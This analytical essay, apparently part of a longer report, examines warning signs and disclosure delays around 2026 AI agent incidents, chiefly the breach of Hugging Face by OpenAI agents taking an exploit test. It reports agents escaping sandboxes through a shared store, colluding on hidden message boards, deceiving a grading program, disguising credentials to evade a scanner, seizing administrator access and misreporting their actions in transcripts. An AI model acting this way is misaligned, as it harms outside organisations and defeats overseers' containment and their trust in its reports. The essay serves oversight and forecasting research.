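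The first three incidents had begun by 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but an outsider counting confirmed incidents that day would have counted none of them. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic may have found its cases by rechecking old tests after it heard about the Hugging Face incident.

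These delays use up most of the warning time that a short-range indicator could give. The short range extends to about 91 days, so a sign that others learn of after 84 days gives them about one week of warning.

A delay includes the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the Medicare case, which involved non-public data according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 to tell the Australian government. In the Hugging Face case, detection took nine days and disclosure took one more. Faster detection would therefore have helped more than faster disclosure in both cases.

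Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Dubach notes in a blog post on the incident that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to the breach. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it published its disclosure, without knowing who was responsible. When an incident has a victim who notices it, outsiders may hear of it sooner from the victim than from the developer.

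A first disclosure can also leave out most of what matters. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who investigated the breach, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that after reading the early accounts she assumed a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for the answers to their test. The investigation instead found that about 1,200 agents had worked together, mostly to deceive the program that marked the test. The public learned this on 26 August, 46 days after the breach began.

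The two autumn incidents came out within weeks, but this is weak evidence that companies had become quicker to disclose. The table could include only incidents that had emerged by early December, when an October incident that took four months to emerge would still have been secret. Companies may have become quicker, since OpenAI has now published a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Details of the Epoch AI case are also limited. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the research company running the agents identified them as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that Epoch AI could not confirm this.

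Public cases are probably a tiny share of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intention. If the companies had 20,000 incidents, 44 would be about one in 450. Many of the incidents under investigation may turn out to be trivial or harmless, but outsiders cannot check.

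### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for the events that followed.

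| Date | Sign | Who noticed at the time | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First known case of agents leaving a file of their own in the store | Apparently no one | 82 |
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tries to get out through the store and fails | Apparently no one | 64 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a file | Apparently no one | 60 |
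| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | An internal team, at about that time | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the network | Responders, who let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents have taken administrator-level control of the store | Responders, who take it offline | 6 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently no one | 3 |

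All these signs fall within the short range. Staff noticed three of them, 46, 14 and 6 days ahead. None of the signs indicated when the breach would happen, and nobody could have predicted with much confidence that Hugging Face would be the victim. Agents had already used leaked login details to create files on the site on 26 May, but they did so during unrelated work that OpenAI has not connected to the breach.

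Staff could have justified stopping the test without knowing when a breach would happen or whom it would affect. If a week's delay cost a hundredth as much as a breach, the cost-loss rule would have favoured stopping at any probability of a breach above 1%. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board and to move through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

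The knowledge was also scattered. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders in June, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders of incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Grabo and Wohlstetter found the same problem in military intelligence, where one office often held a report that another needed.

OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day. The repairs closed particular routes without changing what had led the agents to look for a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubted better security controls alone would prevent a repeat.

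That reason was often an impossible task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Few indicators have a ratio this high, but OpenAI calculated the figures after the breach and from a single test. Staff could also have checked weeks ahead which tasks no model had ever solved, and used that to predict which agents were likely to misbehave, though not when.

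Earlier signs appeared in training. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had also risen sharply. OpenAI had the records before the breach but had not looked for the pattern.

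*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the last few days from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. An agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. A monitor counting messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated would have had more than two days to raise the alarm.

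Their investigation supports OpenAI's account of those days but not of the months before. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June–13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so the evidence for the signs from April and May comes only from OpenAI. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they said the agents were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for much deeper access in such cases, including interviews with staff and the ability to run the models.

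OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a new one. The system would also have given less notice than the June alert, which staff set aside.

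### The same signs without a breach

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post a result on a public website. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner. OpenAI paused access, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then let some staff use the model again. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

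An analyst can't tell whether that first alarm was false or whether the pause prevented something worse, which is the warning paradox again. The reassurance was also narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI had been watching one deployment closely while agents in its test environment had much less supervision. OpenAI published the reassurance on 20 July, the same day its staff traced the Hugging Face breach to their own agents.

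METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave a broader warning, about small rogue deployments. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, almost four months before the breach. METR also reported cheating by AI in June. Whether the warning about rogue deployments came true depends on how the term is defined, because people at OpenAI had started the agents that attacked Hugging Face and knew they were running, but didn't know what they were doing.

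Many similar signs led to no known breach. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 25 involved both exceeding instructions and hiding it, and far fewer break-ins at outside organisations have come to light. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. One tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Deception and overreach therefore seem too common to predict a particular breach. An agent gaining administrator control of a shared system is rarer and probably a better warning sign, but nobody has published how often it happens without further harm.

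Such signs are hard to score when incidents are discovered late. Suppose an analyst inside OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet on 26 May and predicted that an OpenAI agent would get into an outside organisation's system within four weeks. On 23 June she would have recorded a false alarm. In August she would have changed it to a hit, because the Medicare incident had happened on 18 June, 23 days after the sign.

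### Signs of a deployment decision

The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so people who watched for product launches would have had no reason to expect trouble. If running a dangerous model inside the company with weak safeguards counts as deployment, the decision that mattered was to restart the tests on 7 July, and only insiders knew about it.

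Outsiders can at least see changes in a company's safety policy. Anthropic's revised policy, which dropped the old pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February 2026, five to nine weeks before the company's first test incident. The timing alone doesn't make the change a successful warning. Anthropic blamed the incident on badly configured tests, which have no obvious connection to the pledge, and Google and OpenAI had incidents in the same few months. The revision is more useful for predicting Anthropic's later decisions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A strong release by a rival should therefore make an Anthropic pause less likely.

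Competitive pressure alone is a poor indicator of timing, because the leading companies have competed closely throughout 2025 and 2026, whether they were releasing models or holding them back.

Warnings from current and former staff can reveal how a company makes decisions. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a company post on safety, which he thought leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The responders' advice in June 2026 fits his concern. They let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed that burden of proof for its most serious alerts. Its treatment of Astra that August went against his prediction, because the company halted work when it could not rule out a critical cyber capability. His warning came 15 months before the June decision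 and named no model, so it could not have helped anyone predict when an event would happen.

Staged access gives better information about release dates, because a company that gives a model to a few customers usually plans to release it more widely. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and said paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. It kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An observer could have predicted the wider release quite accurately, but only a few days ahead.

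The same reasoning would have failed for the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its limits in tests.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the decision | Possible critical cyber ability, then confirmed | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
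| Decision | Release with restrictions | No public release in October as planned |
| Public notice of the problem | 27 days before release | When the press reported the decision |

Someone who looked only at danger ratings could have predicted both decisions wrongly. OpenAI released Astra even though it had given the model its highest cyber rating ever and had paused much of the work on it. A plausible explanation is that a company can limit a dangerous ability by filtering requests and choosing customers, while a model that ignores its limits may be unsafe with any customer. If so, tests of whether a model obeys may predict release decisions better than tests of what it can do. Two decisions by one company, made weeks apart and soon after a serious incident, are too little evidence to establish this.

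OpenAI has paused work several times since July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the breach. On 18 August it gave the incident and Astra's possible rating as its reasons for slowing other work. Safety work had priority in the move to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Each pause followed an incident or a test result, so a forecaster who expected OpenAI to stay on schedule regardless would have done badly.

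### Which warning level this record reaches

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale runs from 0 to 5. The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the scale because outsiders know a lot about what happened. The level an analyst assigns to the breach depends on their answers to four questions.

| Question | Strict answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen in real use? | No, the agents were taking a test | Yes, they attacked systems that other people relied on |
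| How many indicators appeared? | One, since every act served to cheat on the test | At least three: deception, unauthorised resource acquisition and pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Did the agents conceal what they did? | Only from an automated marker | Yes, in records that people also read |
| Was there measurable harm? | No lasting harm to anyone | Yes, they copied credentials and four private sets of code |

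The Institute for Security and Technology reserves Level 1 for behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, so the breach is at Level 1 under the strict answers. Under the broad answers, it meets most of the conditions for Level 4. Level 3 seems the most defensible reading for the whole record of 2026, since similar incidents happened at several companies. That reading depends on accepting that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches outside systems. The breach is also a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, which the institute did not have in February.

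Even the facts about concealment are in dispute. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported the agent's actions in places. They may be referring to different records. The false entries Wijk and colleagues saw were small and fairly obvious, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

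Level 5 requires that control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is widespread. The repairs of 5 and 6 July failed, and on 19 July agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this a significant loss of control. But OpenAI regained control and had shut down nearly all copies of the model by 23 July, and the institute has no level for a loss of control that lasts two weeks and then ends.

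### Proposals for a government warning council

Jen Easterly led the American government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025. In her opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she argues that the United States needs a council to assemble weak signals about AI before a disaster makes them obvious. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true.

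Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive it and could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. Her former agency brought competing companies together to share information about cyber threats, but she says that effort lacked regular meetings and an official who had to act on the results.

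Such a council would probably have helped most by connecting cases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had incidents between April and June, and officials who knew about two of them might have asked the third company to check its own tests. But a council can only discuss what companies have noticed. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, and in early July its leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board. A council that met weekly would have met only about twice between the 27 June alert and the breach.

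Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week also carries a risk Grabo described, that readers stop believing people who always present the worst case. The council could reduce this risk by giving each scenario a probability and a deadline, which would also allow its forecasts to be scored. Outsiders could not score them, however, because the assessments would be classified.

The European Union has been slower but has legal powers. Its AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. It made the requests in October, at least ten weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that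 the European Commission planned formal proceedings, perhaps as early as that month. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. EU law exempts some research activities, so the companies may dispute whether it covers tests.

### Whether warning incidents lead to action

People who study AI risk sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to make governments and companies act but short of a catastrophe. This works only if people notice the incident, blame AI for it and still have time to respond. The Hugging Face incident met these conditions unusually well. An outside company was the victim, the developer admitted responsibility, and investigators read the agents' own reasoning.

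Easterly points out that nobody suffered consequential harm, which makes the incident easy to dismiss. She compares it with the warnings before 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. These cases show that institutions can ignore good evidence, but all four ended in disaster, so they can't show how often institutions ignore a warning and nothing happens.

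People may also stop reacting to repeated incidents. In July the blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, "We have become numb to all this." He was responding to OpenAI's account of its long-running model, which would have been startling a few years earlier. Fuller disclosure could make this worse. OpenAI's November report included scripts that an agent never ran, and if companies publish every near miss, readers will find it harder to pick out the next serious case.

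An incident can also lead to more use of AI, since defenders want the same tools as attackers. OpenAI's technical report recommends "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes" as one response to the breach. That may be sensible security advice, but it differs from the restraint that many advocates of warning shots have in mind.

So far the companies have responded more than pessimists might have expected. OpenAI paused training twice, rebuilt its test environment and shelved a model. Governments have mostly requested information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by late August the attorney general of Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The companies' measures are easier to reverse than a law would be.

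The breach has made people quicker to suspect AI, sometimes wrongly. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence could be responsible, although he was almost certain the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

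Cotra fears there may not be another warning as clear. The agents in July were trying to fool a marking program and took little care to hide from people, but a later group might try to hide from them. In late August she thought leading models would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, by the end of February 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027.

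Both forecasts are still open, and both concern models' capabilities rather than their behavior. They are not independent, because Cotra and Amodei were reacting to the same breach. Scoring them would require agreeing on a test for each ability before the forecast dates. If Cotra is right about concealment, a rogue deployment could begin before her deadline and still be unrecorded when it passes.
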